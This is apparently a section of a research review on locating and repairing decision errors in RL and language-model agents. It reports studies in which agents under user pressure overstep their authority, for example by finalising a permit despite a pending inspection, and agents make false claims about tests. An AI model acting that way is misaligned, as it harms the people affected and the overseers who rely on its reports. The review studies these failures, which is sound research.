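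For robots, an expert can sometimes take the place of a solver. Ciftci and colleagues (2026) come close to the missing test by comparing criticality scores with the distance between the policy's action and the expert's. But that distance isn't the same as lost value, because two quite different movements can work equally well.

In larger games, researchers could plant the mistakes themselves. The simplest way is to override a trained agent in chosen situations, such as by making a car accelerate whenever it comes up behind a lorry. But this would give methods with access to the network an unfair advantage. The network would still rate braking highest, so comparing its ratings with the car's actions would expose the fault immediately. A fault that arises during training, like the hidden ship in Space Invaders, is more realistic because it also affects the agent's own estimates.

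Such faults are hard to design. Olson and colleagues tried hiding half of the screen from the agent, but it stayed in the visible half, which made the fault obvious. When they hid the bullets, the agent spent most of the game under the barriers. Hiding the barriers made no difference because the agent learned where they were, and when the enemies were hidden it never learned to play well. Even with the fault they chose, the agent needed 160 million steps of training.

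A fair test should include both mistakes the agent makes every time and mistakes it makes occasionally, because a measure of inconsistency is much more likely to find the occasional ones.

Planted mistakes allow a better estimate of recall than of precision. Suppose a method flags 100 decisions, including 15 of the 20 planted mistakes. Its recall for planted mistakes is 75%. Its precision is at least 15%, but could be higher because the other 85 flags may include mistakes that nobody planted. Measuring precision would require checking those flags in a simulator.

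CoinRun already has a planted fault, and the coin's position shows roughly where the agent goes wrong. Trinh and colleagues' experiment with requests for help in this game shows the value of a random control, because without one, both uncertainty and anomaly detection would have seemed useful for finding the agent's mistakes.

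## What located decisions reveal about why agents fail

Suppose an agent driving a car accelerates into a lorry. Its network may not have detected the lorry, or may never have learned that lorries are dangerous. The reward may have favoured speed over safety, or the agent may have chosen to brake but the brakes failed. The crash happens at the same moment in all four cases, but each needs a different fix.

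### Two plausible readings

Guo and colleagues conclude from the steps EDGE highlighted that the agent lost the game of Pong described earlier because it was out of position. In a winning game, EDGE highlighted the moment the agent hit a shot into a corner that the opponent could barely reach.

Being out of position explains why the agent missed, but not how it got out of position. It may have misjudged a bounce or recovered too slowly from its previous shot. Replaying the game from earlier steps with different moves would show when the agent could last have saved the point, but not why it moved the wrong way.

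BET's case study is a StarCraft II battle in which two mobile units, called stalkers, attack a stationary defensive structure. The structure is stronger than either stalker, so they have to take turns absorbing its fire. Liu and colleagues found four patterns of behaviour in the Bones: advancing, surrounding the enemy, attacking, and hit-and-run. According to BET, the agent is most likely to err when choosing between attacking and hit-and-run. Liu and colleagues find this plausible because a badly damaged stalker should retreat and let the healthier one take the damage.

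This could be a real weakness, but BET would probably flag the same states for a perfect agent, because good play requires switching from attack to retreat at some level of health, and the states just above and below that level are very similar. The confusion may also exist only in BET. If health is one of many features, two states that differ only in health are close together by BET's measure of distance, even if the agent's network distinguishes them perfectly. The agent won nearly all of its battles, so any confusion rarely made it lose. Researchers could test for the weakness directly by starting battles at different levels of health, trying both actions, and checking whether the agent chooses the one that wins more often.

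### Hiding the opponent

Guo and colleagues tested one of their interpretations. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, they studied a runner whose opponent had been trained to exploit it. Instead of blocking the way, this opponent drops to the ground, and the runner often falls over too. In a game the runner lost, EDGE gave the most weight to the steps with these odd movements. In a game the runner won, the opponent moved in a similar way, but EDGE gave those steps less weight.

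Guo and colleagues suspected that seeing the opponent misled the runner, so they hid the opponent from it at the critical steps. The runner's win rate rose by 35.30 percentage points. This is much stronger evidence than the interpretations of Pong and StarCraft II, because they removed the suspected cause and the result changed.

It is less clear how much the choice of steps mattered. Hiding the opponent at steps picked by four other methods also helped, by between 8.54 and 25.42 points. EDGE's gain was about ten points larger than the next best method's, but the comparison does not include random steps or hiding the opponent for the whole game. If hiding it throughout worked just as well, the experiment would still identify the cause, but locating the critical steps would have added little.

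The experiment also does not explain why the runner reacts so badly. Its information about the opponent was accurate, so the fault is in its response. The most likely explanation is that it had never trained against an opponent that behaves like this. Training it against such opponents would test this explanation.

### Which obstacles caused the crash?

Hiding the opponent is a case of the simplest causal test, which removes something and checks whether the result changes. This test can fail when there are several causes. If two arsonists each drop a match in a forest and either match is enough to start the fire, removing one match doesn't prevent it. The car with two chances to move over before its exit posed the same kind of problem.

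Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality handles such cases by also considering changes to several things at once, so each arsonist counts as a cause. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles on a track.

Their explanation of a crash is a set of obstacles that still causes it when all the others are removed, but no longer does if any more are removed. The explanation can include only obstacles the car observed, since those further down the track can't have influenced it. The car also has to hit the same obstacle as before, because removing obstacles sometimes leads to a different crash.

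Trying every combination of obstacles soon takes too long, so they use a measure called responsibility to guide the search. If removing obstacle A alone prevents the crash, A has a responsibility of 1. If B and C both have to go, each has a responsibility of 1/2. The search works as follows:

1. Remove random groups of obstacles, rerun the simulation each time, and record which removals change the outcome.
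2. Use the smallest successful removals to estimate each obstacle's responsibility.
3. Start with an empty track and add obstacles in order of responsibility until the original crash happens again.
4. Try every subset of the added obstacles to find the smallest one that still causes the crash.

Elimelech and colleagues tested this on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table shows the median number of simulation runs.

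| Obstacles on track | Every combination | Guided, 100 random removals | Guided, 200 random removals | Obstacles in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 2 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 3 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 3 |

The guided search found the smallest possible explanation in every case. It saved a lot of work in complex scenes if it began with enough random removals, but it was slower than trying everything when there were only six obstacles. Skipping the last step reduced the effort for 15 obstacles to 207 runs, but the explanations then contained 7.5 obstacles instead of 3.

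*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, moves obstacles instead of removing them. It defines an obstacle's responsibility as 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that alters the outcome. One crash could be avoided by removing any one of five obstacles, so the old measure gave all five a responsibility of 1. The new measure gave 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55 to the three obstacles in the explanation, and 0.38 and 0.36 to the other two. A score of 0.90 corresponds to a change of 0.11, and 0.36 to a change of 1.78. In tests on 15 types of track in two driving simulators, the new ranking consistently reduced the number of runs needed to find an explanation.

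These explanations identify the part of the environment that led to the crash, but not the wrong decision or the fault behind it. The search doesn't check whether a better driver could have avoided the crash, and several sets of obstacles may each explain it. Still, a scene with three obstacles is much easier to investigate than one with fifteen. A researcher could replay it with different steering, or move an obstacle and see whether the agent reacts.

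### Which experiences led to the decision?

An agent's decisions also have causes in its training. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) traces these causes by replaying the training with some of the agent's bad experiences removed or altered. A bad experience is a training step in which something went wrong, such as the agent colliding, leaving the road or getting too close to another object.

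Irfan and colleagues train an agent to drive in the simulator CARLA and store its action values in a table instead of a neural network. Each training step updates one entry, so they can repeat the whole training exactly from a log. They compare three versions of the agent. The first learns from every logged step, the second skips the bad experiences, and the third keeps them but removes their penalties. The difference between the second and third shows whether the experience itself or its penalty mattered.

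Training had six stages, from a straight road to a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked car and a pedestrian. The table shows how often each version reached the goal from 40 test positions in the three stages where the replays made a clear difference.

| Stage | All experiences | Bad experiences skipped | Penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
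| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the other three stages, the versions differed by at most two successes. In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties hurt performance more than skipping the experiences did, probably because the agent then learned that a dangerous action brought progress without a penalty.

Irfan and colleagues acknowledge that part of the apparently decisive result for the full task may come from how many training steps they removed. Bad experiences made up 22% of the steps in that stage, and they did not remove an equal number of ordinary steps for comparison.

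They also explain individual decisions. At one junction, the agent steered left and braked, which it valued 6.14 points higher than driving straight on with the throttle open. In training episode 435, it had driven straight on from the same state and left the road. Without that single experience, it would have preferred going straight by 1.49 points. Most of the preference for turning came from the experience's penalty, because with only the penalty removed, the agent would still have turned, but by a margin of just 0.48.

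Irfan and colleagues examined 47 such decisions, each taken shortly before one of the altered versions failed. In 46 cases, removing or neutralising a small group of bad experiences made the original agent choose the same action as the failing version. A single experience was enough in 25 cases. But the agent often had almost no preference to begin with. In the full task, the median gap between its two best actions was 0.009, so a small change could reverse its choice.

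To test whether these decisions mattered, Irfan and colleagues let an altered version drive up to the decision and then handed control to the original agent. The original agent reached the goal in three of nine cases. Without the experiences that explained its choice, the agent failed in all nine. In the six cases where the original agent failed, it took over one to four steps before the car left the road, which was too late to recover. An explanation of the last decision before a failure can therefore be correct without identifying the decision that made the failure unavoidable.

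All these cases explain how the original agent avoids a failure that damaged copies of it suffer. The original agent also failed from seven of the 40 positions in the full task, but the study doesn't trace those failures. Researchers could use the same replay to look for experiences whose removal would correct a wrong choice, but they couldn't use it to find experiences the agent never had. If a car never met a lorry in training, the log has no such encounters to remove, and a researcher would have to add some and train the agent again.

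Exact replay also depends on the table. In a neural network, one training step changes weights that affect many states, so Irfan and colleagues expect larger agents to need approximate methods.

### When the policy is not at fault

An agent can also fail because the system carries out a different action from the one its policy chose. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) defines the task of finding such faults. The diagnoser is given the policy, a simulator of normal operation and a record of the states the agent passed through. If the record is too unlikely under normal operation, the diagnoser must find a fault that explains it.

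A faulty action is easy to detect if the policy always picks the same action in a state and that action always has the same effect. If a taxi's policy chooses south but the taxi moves north, something has gone wrong with that action. Chance makes faults harder to detect. On the slippery ice of Frozen Lake, an agent that chooses right moves right, up or down with equal probability. Suppose a fault turns every "right" into "up", so that the agent moves up, left or right instead. Moves up or right look normal, and only a move left proves that there is a fault. Away from the edges, the chance that the agent hasn't moved left after five attempts is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%.

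Faults may also be intermittent, and the record may be missing some states or parts of states. How much a diagnosis explains depends on the information the diagnoser has about possible faults. With only a model of how the system should behave, it can report that the action "right" is faulty. It also needs a description of each possible fault to report that "right" has turned into "up".

Natan and colleagues provide a benchmark with seven environments: Acrobot, CartPole, Mountain Car, Taxi, Frozen Lake, Breakout and Pong. They ran trained policies while a known fault replaced some or all of the chosen actions. Each environment has ten types of fault and 10,000 runs, except CartPole, which has three types and 3,000 runs. They present the benchmark as a new research direction and do not report how well any algorithm solves it.

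Because the benchmark's faults are known, a diagnosis can be graded as right or wrong, which is impossible for the interpretations of Pong and StarCraft II. But the benchmark contains no faulty policies, so success on it wouldn't show that a method can explain bad decisions. It is still relevant to methods that work from logs. If a log contains the actions the system carried out rather than the actions the policy chose, BET would treat an intermittent motor fault as inconsistent decision-making. Recording both the chosen and the executed action would prevent this.

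### Finding the decisive step in language-model agents

Agents controlled by language models write messages and call tools by name, so their records are easier to read. A transcript can therefore seem to show why an agent failed even when it doesn't.

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tested 12 such agents in 1,072 simulated work scenarios, in which another model played a user who pressed the agent to overstep its limits. They then analysed 170 episodes that an automated judge had labelled unsafe. Four causes covered 143 of them, or 84.1%:

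| Primary cause | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what the agent was authorised to do | 48 |
| Giving in to pressure | 40 |
| Misinterpreting the context | 29 |
| Failing to consider the consequences | 26 |

The first unsafe step came within the agent's first two turns in 54.7% of the episodes. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures arise early, but the main tests allowed at most four turns. If first errors were spread evenly over four turns, half would fall in the first two. In a separate test with 180 scenarios, raising the limit from four turns to ten increased the share of unsafe episodes from 43.3% to 49.4%, so some failures take longer to develop.

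The causes are also less certain than the percentages make them seem. In one scenario, an agent had to update a building permit. A summary stated all inspections had passed, but the original records showed a fire-safety inspection was still pending. The agent looked at the records, reported no discrepancy when the user urged it to hurry, and finalised the permit. It may have misread the records or given in to pressure, and the transcript fits both explanations. Repeating the episode without the pressure would help distinguish the two. Even the basic safety labels are uncertain, since two human annotators agreed on only 80% of 160 episodes.

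Jia and colleagues varied one possible cause of failure by running every scenario with two sets of instructions. One set told the agent it was trusted to act independently, and the other stressed its limits and the risks of its actions. The second set reduced unsafe behaviour in most models, which supports the idea that poor judgement of authority causes some of the failures. It helped less in scenarios with misleading information or long chains of steps, which suggests that failures in those scenarios have other causes.

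Other researchers try to find the step that caused a failure. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest wrong step whose correction would have led to success. It uses a language model to work out which steps rely on information from earlier ones. It then flags suspicious steps, traces where their information came from and whether later steps used or corrected it, and compares the candidates.

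In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the correct table at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* when it compared the rankings, so the final answer at step 19 was five instead of six. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error, although the error became visible only at step 19.

The table shows DeFA's best results on two collections of failed runs. For Who&When, annotators labelled the decisive step in each run after it had failed. According to *ReCast* (2026), for Who&When Pro researchers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed.

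| Measure | Who&When, 184 runs | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact step, DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| Exact step, next best method | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| Responsible agent, DeFA | 72.3% | 85.4% |
| Type of error, DeFA | not tested | 41.0% |

On Who&When Pro, DeFA found the right step about twice as often as it named the right type of error. This is some of the clearest evidence that knowing where an agent failed doesn't tell us why. Finding the step also becomes much harder in long runs. DeFA's accuracy was 17.2% in the longest Who&When runs, which had 33 to 130 steps.

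The labels treated as correct answers are open to dispute. *ReplayRCA* (2026) points out that a run may have several valid repair points, while a label usually marks only one. It also cites a finding that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test suites, but does little better than chance on failures whose decisive step a replay can confirm.

*ReplayRCA* proposes returning to the state before the suspected step, correcting the action and letting the agent continue. It compares the result with a placebo, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any useful correction. For example, *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) describes DoVer, a method that accepts a correction if it succeeds in two of three replays. If an agent would recover half the time anyway, a useless correction would also pass that test half the time.

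Replaying a run with one step corrected can miss serious errors. If either of two independent errors is enough to ruin the task, correcting one still leaves the other, so the run has no decisive step by DeFA's definition. Testing pairs of corrections would reveal both errors, but a run with 100 steps has 4,950 pairs.

### Telling the causes apart

The four possible causes of the lorry crash call for different evidence.

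| Cause | What went wrong | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The system did not carry out the chosen action | The chosen and executed actions differ, or the next state is very unlikely after the chosen action |
| Objective | The reward favours unwanted behaviour | The unwanted behaviour earns more reward than the intended behaviour |
| Perception | Important information is missing or distorted | The same policy chooses better when it receives the correct information |
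| Training experience | The agent learned the wrong response to correct information | The decision improves after training with different experiences, while the inputs and reward stay the same |

Checking execution first makes sense because a good log may be enough. Checking the objective also requires an example of the intended behaviour, so that someone can compare its reward with the reward for what the agent did. In the boat race, this comparison suggests that the reward is at fault, whereas in cases of goal misgeneralisation it suggests that the training is.

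Perception and training are harder to separate as causes of failure. Irfan and colleagues' driving agent receives only seven features as input, and two different situations can look identical to it. If one requires braking and the other doesn't, more training can't teach the agent to choose correctly in both. Adding a feature that distinguishes them would show that perception was the problem, although the agent would have to retrain to use it. In CoinRun, the two causes overlap, because the network apparently failed to represent the coin as a result of training that never required the agent to notice it.

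A successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the cause of a failure. If a robot's left and right motors are swapped, further training can teach the policy to choose left when the robot needs to go right. Performance improves, but the fault was in the wiring, and the retrained policy will fail once someone fixes it.

*CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, tries to avoid this mistake. Where possible, it replays a failure while changing the model, its instructions and its tools independently. It also warns that a lack of similar training examples doesn't by itself explain an error. If the replays can't isolate one cause, it records several causes or marks the cause as unknown, so that the model doesn't learn to work around a broken tool.

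## Whether locating mistakes helps to correct them

One practical way to test an explanation is to correct the agent's actions at the steps the method flags as mistakes. If the agent does err there, better actions should improve its results. But a correction can fail because the new actions are bad, even if the method found the right steps. It can also succeed only because the agent got more training, in which case training it on other steps might have helped as much.

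### Looking up a better action

Guo and colleagues repaired agents without retraining them:

1. Collect games that the agent lost, and use EDGE to find the five most important consecutive steps in each.
2. Replay each game ten times with random actions at those steps.
3. If a replay ends in a win, store the random actions in a table, together with the states in which they occurred.
4. In new games, use the stored action whenever the current state matches one in the table. Otherwise, follow the original policy.

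Over 500 games, the patch raised the agent's win rate by 2.75 percentage points in Pong, 2.91 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 1.21 in Kick-And-Defend. In Pong, patches guided by three of the four rival methods lowered the win rate, by up to 3.66 points. Guo and colleagues blame these drops on false positives, where the patch overrides an action that was already good.

Such errors are easy to make with this procedure. Suppose the agent wins 30% of replays with random actions that don't help, because the opponent sometimes misses. The chance of at least one win in ten replays is then 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, so nearly every lost game would add useless actions to the table. Testing each stored action several more times would remove many of them.

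The gains also did not reappear in a later test. Cheng and colleagues applied the same patch in You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend while developing StateMask. Using the steps EDGE picked didn't improve the win rate in either game, and the largest gain with any of four rankings was 0.75 points.

### Practising from the critical steps

StateMask's own repair method retrains the agent's network instead of adding a table. Cheng and colleagues replay a recorded game up to the start of its most critical run of steps, then let the agent play to the end and learn from the result. The agent can apply what it learns to similar states, whereas a table only helps in states that almost exactly match one of its entries.

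This raised the win rate by 1.87 points in Pong, 2.42 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, 2.40 in Connect 4 and 0.47 in DouDizhu. The gains are small partly because the agents already played well. The Pong agent, for instance, already earned an average reward of 0.906 out of a possible 1.

Weaker agents improved far more. The table shows the gains in percentage points for four of them, three of which were only half trained.

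| Game | StateMask | Lazy gap | Value-max | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 13.60 | 12.00 | 5.40 | 5.80 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 10.26 | 4.78 | 8.43 | 7.42 |
| Connect 4 | 37.60 | 36.20 | 35.80 | 24.80 |
| Breakthrough | 69.00 | 68.80 | 65.80 | 68.40 |

An agent whose training stopped halfway will usually improve with more training, wherever that training starts. A ranking that is much better for attacking an agent can be no better for choosing these starting points. In Breakthrough, StateMask's ranking was far more effective than EDGE's for attacking the fully trained agent, but it hardly mattered which ranking was used to choose where further training started.

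Neither team's repair results include a control in which the agent gets the same amount of training from randomly chosen states, so they don't establish whether the location matters.

### Mixing critical and ordinary starts

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, added the missing control and changed the repair. They suspected that an agent that practises only from critical states will become good at those states and worse at reaching them. RICE therefore mixes the starting points:

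1. With probability p, run the original agent for an episode and use a mask network to find the most critical state in it. Start the next training episode there.
2. Otherwise, start from the beginning as usual.
3. Let the agent play on and train it with PPO, adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

The bonus comes from two further networks, one with fixed random weights and another that learns to predict the first one's output. The prediction is poor in states the agent has rarely visited, so the prediction error measures novelty. As the agent explores, the bonus shrinks towards zero.

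Starting partway through an episode makes exploration easier. Suppose a junction lies 20 moves from the start, and an exploring agent has a 5% chance of ruining the episode on each move. It would reach the junction in only 36% of episodes. RICE can start the agent at the junction, so it can explore the part of the task that needs work. Values of p between 0.25 and 0.5 generally worked best.

### What the theory assumes

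Cheng and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far the retrained agent can fall short of the best policy:

shortfall ≤ constant × ε/(1 − γ)² × the largest value of d\*(s)/d(s).

Here ε limits how much the retrained agent could still gain, on average, by changing one action, and γ is the discount factor. d\*(s) is the share of time the best policy spends in state s, and d(s) is the corresponding share for the states from which RICE selects its starts. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in some state and that state makes up only 1% of the selection, the last factor is at least 10. Cheng and colleagues argue that selecting critical states makes this factor smaller than selecting random ones, which lowers the limit. A lower limit doesn't guarantee a smaller shortfall, however, and the argument depends on three assumptions:

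- The original agent already visits every state that the best policy visits.
- In every state, the agent's own behaviour is at least as good as acting at random.
- Whenever one policy earns more than another, it also covers the best policy's states at least as well.

The first assumption fails if the agent has barely learned the task. In a version of Mountain Car, the original agent rarely left the starting area, so there were no useful critical states to find. RICE did no better there than the exploration bonus alone.

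The second assumption rules out the worst kind of mistake, where even a random action would do better than the agent's own. RICE relies on this assumption because it trains its mask to maximise the return plus a bonus for masking, and such a mask rates harmful decisions as unimportant. RICE will therefore tend to restart the agent in states where it acts well and a different action could greatly reduce the return. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the agent may have already learned the best action in a critical state, so practising there achieves little.

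They check the third assumption only for a task with two states, and it can fail in larger tasks. Suppose the fastest way to work is through a tunnel. One driver tries the tunnel every other day but gets lost in it, while another always takes a slower bridge. The second driver does better overall, but that driver's experience covers the best route less well.

### Critical states against random ones

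The table shows the average result in four simulated robot tasks and four applications. Higher is better throughout. The last row gives the percentage of modified malicious programs that a detector failed to recognise, a task researchers use to test detectors. "RICE, random" uses the same mixture and exploration bonus as the full method but picks a random state from the episode.

| Task | Before | Further PPO training | Critical starts only | RICE, random | RICE, critical |
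|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
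| Malware evasion | 42.2% | 49.3% | 50.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |

RICE with critical states did best in every task. It also beat Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, in which the old policy plays the first part of an episode before a new one takes over.

In the four robot tasks, however, starting from random states produced between 86% and 94% of the same improvement, so most of the gain there came from extra practice. In Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the robot moves forward by repeating a cycle of steps, so one starting point is probably almost as useful as another.

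The choice of state mattered much more in the applications. Random states produced 21% of the improvement in driving, 33% in mining and 42% in malware evasion, and they made the network defender worse. The malware results varied a lot between runs, so that comparison is less certain. The results are good evidence that critical states can be better places to practise, but they don't show that the agent was making mistakes in them.

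Retraining only from critical states made the driving agent and the network defender worse than before the repair. A separate malware experiment shows why. After this kind of retraining, the agent succeeded in 50.8% of tests from critical states but only 36.2% of tests from the normal start, compared with 33.8% before the repair. When retraining mixed the two kinds of start, the agent succeeded in 58.4% of tests from the normal start, and adding the exploration bonus raised this to 68.2%.

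### Repairs that involve a person

A person may be able to name a better action that an exploring agent would find only by chance. Cheng and colleagues describe methods by Guan and colleagues (2021) and van Waveren and colleagues (2022) that use such advice. After a failure, a person points out what the agent should have done or must not do, and the agent learns to follow this advice at the important steps. The person need not be an expert, but has to find those steps first, and giving good advice is difficult when there are many possible actions.

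People can also use an explanation to find a fault outside the policy. In the malware task, Cheng and colleagues noticed that the agent often repeated the same modification. It received a similar reward each time, but the mask network rated only the first use as important. This led them to examine the reward, which compared the detector's current score with its initial score. If the first modification lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, the agent earns 0.2. If it then repeats the modification without lowering the score further, it earns another 0.2.

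They changed the reward to depend only on the current and next states, and tripled the intermediate rewards. An agent trained with the new reward succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 42.2% under the old one and 57.5% after RICE's retraining. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The new agent also did slightly better than the 68.2% that the best retrained agent reached under the old reward in the separate malware experiment.

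### Training search agents where they hesitate

Language-model agents learn from long runs in which many steps are routine. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the results. It gives every action in a run the same credit, so the useless steps in a successful run get as much credit as the decisive one.

*CARL* tries to restrict training to the decisive steps of agents that search the web for answers. When its researchers resampled the agent's actions in 294 states, more than half of the states had almost no effect on the final reward, while about 10% had a large effect. Measuring this for every state would be too expensive during training, so CARL uses the entropy of the agent's choice of action as a substitute:

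1. Run the agent on a question from the beginning, eight times in the best-performing version.
2. Estimate the entropy in each state by sampling actions and seeing how probable the agent considered them.
3. Start a new branch from the state with the fewest sampled actions relative to its entropy. Repeat until there are 16 complete runs.
4. Value each state at the average of the states that follow it, and credit each action with the change in value it brings.
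5. Update the agent only on actions from states where it tried more than one.

If one of two searches from the same state leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one, the state has a value of 0.5, and the searches receive credits of +0.5 and −0.5 respectively. The difference between the two runs gives no credit to the steps they share before this point.

The researchers tested CARL on seven sets of questions, scoring answers by F1, which measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. With a model of 4 billion parameters and at most ten actions per run, CARL scored 58.4 and GRPO 57.0. With up to 32 actions, CARL scored 59.2 and GRPO 57.4, and CARL updated the model on 72% fewer actions. On harder tests with live web access, CARL improved accuracy from 30.6% to 32.5% on GAIA and from 53.2% to 57.1% on Frames, but made no difference on xBench-DeepSearch.

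CARL also passes the random-state test, at least on the ten-action version. Starting the branches from random states lowered the score from 58.4 to 56.2, below GRPO's 57.0, although the agent learned from almost as many actions. This suggests that branching helped only when it started from well-chosen states.

CARL can still miss mistakes that the agent makes every time, because entropy is low in those states. Even if CARL did branch in such a state, the agent would probably repeat the same action and have no better one to learn from.

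### Which decisions can training improve?

Neither high entropy nor a varying reward guarantees that the choice matters. Suppose an agent gives two responses equally often. In one state, the first response always succeeds and the second always fails. In another, each succeeds half the time, depending on what happens later. The reward varies equally in both states, but the agent can learn to choose better only in the first.

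Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, separate these cases before training. People first propose candidate turns in a conversation and a reward for each. The reward has to capture how the response affects the success of the task, and the model must have room to improve. For each remaining candidate, the method samples eight responses and continues the conversation four times after each. It then splits the variance of the reward into two parts:

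total variance = variance between responses + average variance within responses.

The model can learn only from the variance between responses. Each response's average comes from just four continuations, so the averages also differ by chance. To correct for this, the method subtracts a quarter of the variance within responses from the measured variance between them. It then trains the model only at the turn with the highest corrected value.

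Chen and colleagues tested this on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for using software tools. In some tasks, a tool the model needs is unavailable until the next turn. In others, the user leaves out a necessary detail and supplies it one turn later. The model can fail by acting too early or by not acting once it can. The table shows their results from training a Gemma model at each turn separately.

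| Task and trained turn | Variance between responses | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool, after it arrives (selected) | 0.0267 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Missing tool, before it arrives | 0.0103 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Missing detail, before it arrives (selected) | 0.0361 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Missing detail, after it arrives | 0.0000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

The comparison with the other turn serves the same purpose as a random control. Choosing between the turns at random would have gained an average of 4.9 points on the missing-tool tasks and 2.4 on the missing-detail tasks, compared with 14.3 and 3.8 for the selected turns. The first difference is large enough to show that location mattered. The evidence that the method can reliably find the right location is much weaker, because it made only two choices, and random selection would have got both right a quarter of the time.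 Chen and colleagues also applied the method to other models and tasks, including memory tasks, where it gained up to 16 points, but they describe these as applications rather than matched tests.

Finding the right turn wasn't enough. On the missing-detail tasks, Chen and colleagues also rewarded the model for the whole conversation and varied only which turns it learned from. Accuracy stayed close to its starting level whether the model learned from all turns, random turns or either candidate. On the missing-tool tasks, showing the model correct actions at the selected turn left its accuracy at least six points below where it started, because the model began to call tools when it should have waited.

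### Training just before an error

The methods so far look for decisions that matter or that training can improve. Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *MiRL*, start from errors. They study agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, and they first make a profile of the agent's mistakes:

1. The agent attempts 2,017 tasks, and a larger language model checks each step.
2. When the larger model flags an error, it also writes a correction, so the run can continue and reveal later errors.
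3. Another model sorts the errors into types.

This produced 12,746 errors. Eight types made up 52.1% of them, including false claims about tests and repeated attempts that don't fix the cause of a problem.

Tian and colleagues return the agent to the moment just before an error and let it continue by itself, rather than training it to copy the corrections. The agent earns a reward only if its finished work passes the tests and a judge finds that the agent avoided the error in its next five steps. To restore each situation, they rerun all the earlier commands and check that the outputs are identical. Only 219 of 640 situations passed this check, so the training may favour errors in predictable environments.

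On Terminal-Bench Lite, the trained agent scored 51.8%, compared with 47.4% for TMax-4B, which started from the same model and drew on a pool of 14,600 tasks. MiRL used 35% as many training runs as TMax-4B. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, their scores were close, at 21.1% and 20.2% over 16 evaluations.

Tian and colleagues then added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
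|---|---|---|
| 189 random tasks, from the start | 43.4% | 17.6% |
| 189 tasks containing the errors, from the start | 37.4% | 16.5% |
| The same tasks, from just before the errors | 45.3% | 18.0% |
| The same, with a reward for avoiding the error | 51.8% | 21.3% |

Choosing tasks that contained the errors made the results worse, apparently because these tasks were harder and the agent more often failed every attempt. Starting just before the errors added 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench Lite, but part of this may come from having less of the task left to complete. The comparison doesn't include runs started at random steps, which would separate the two effects. Together, the choice of tasks and starting points gained only 1.9 points over ordinary training on random tasks. Most of the improvement came once the reward also depended on avoiding the particular error.

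Tian and colleagues also measured whether the errors themselves became rarer, which tests repair more directly than a higher score does. They returned the agent to 20 new situations for each of four error types and sampled its behaviour 16 times in each. False claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% according to the judge used in training, and from 29.8% to 11.7% according to a different one. TMax-4B, which learned only from whether its work passed the tests, still made such claims in 22.5% and 28.4% of samples, respectively. Its rate of printing binary files as text also rose from 4.1% to 21.9%, even though its overall score had improved.
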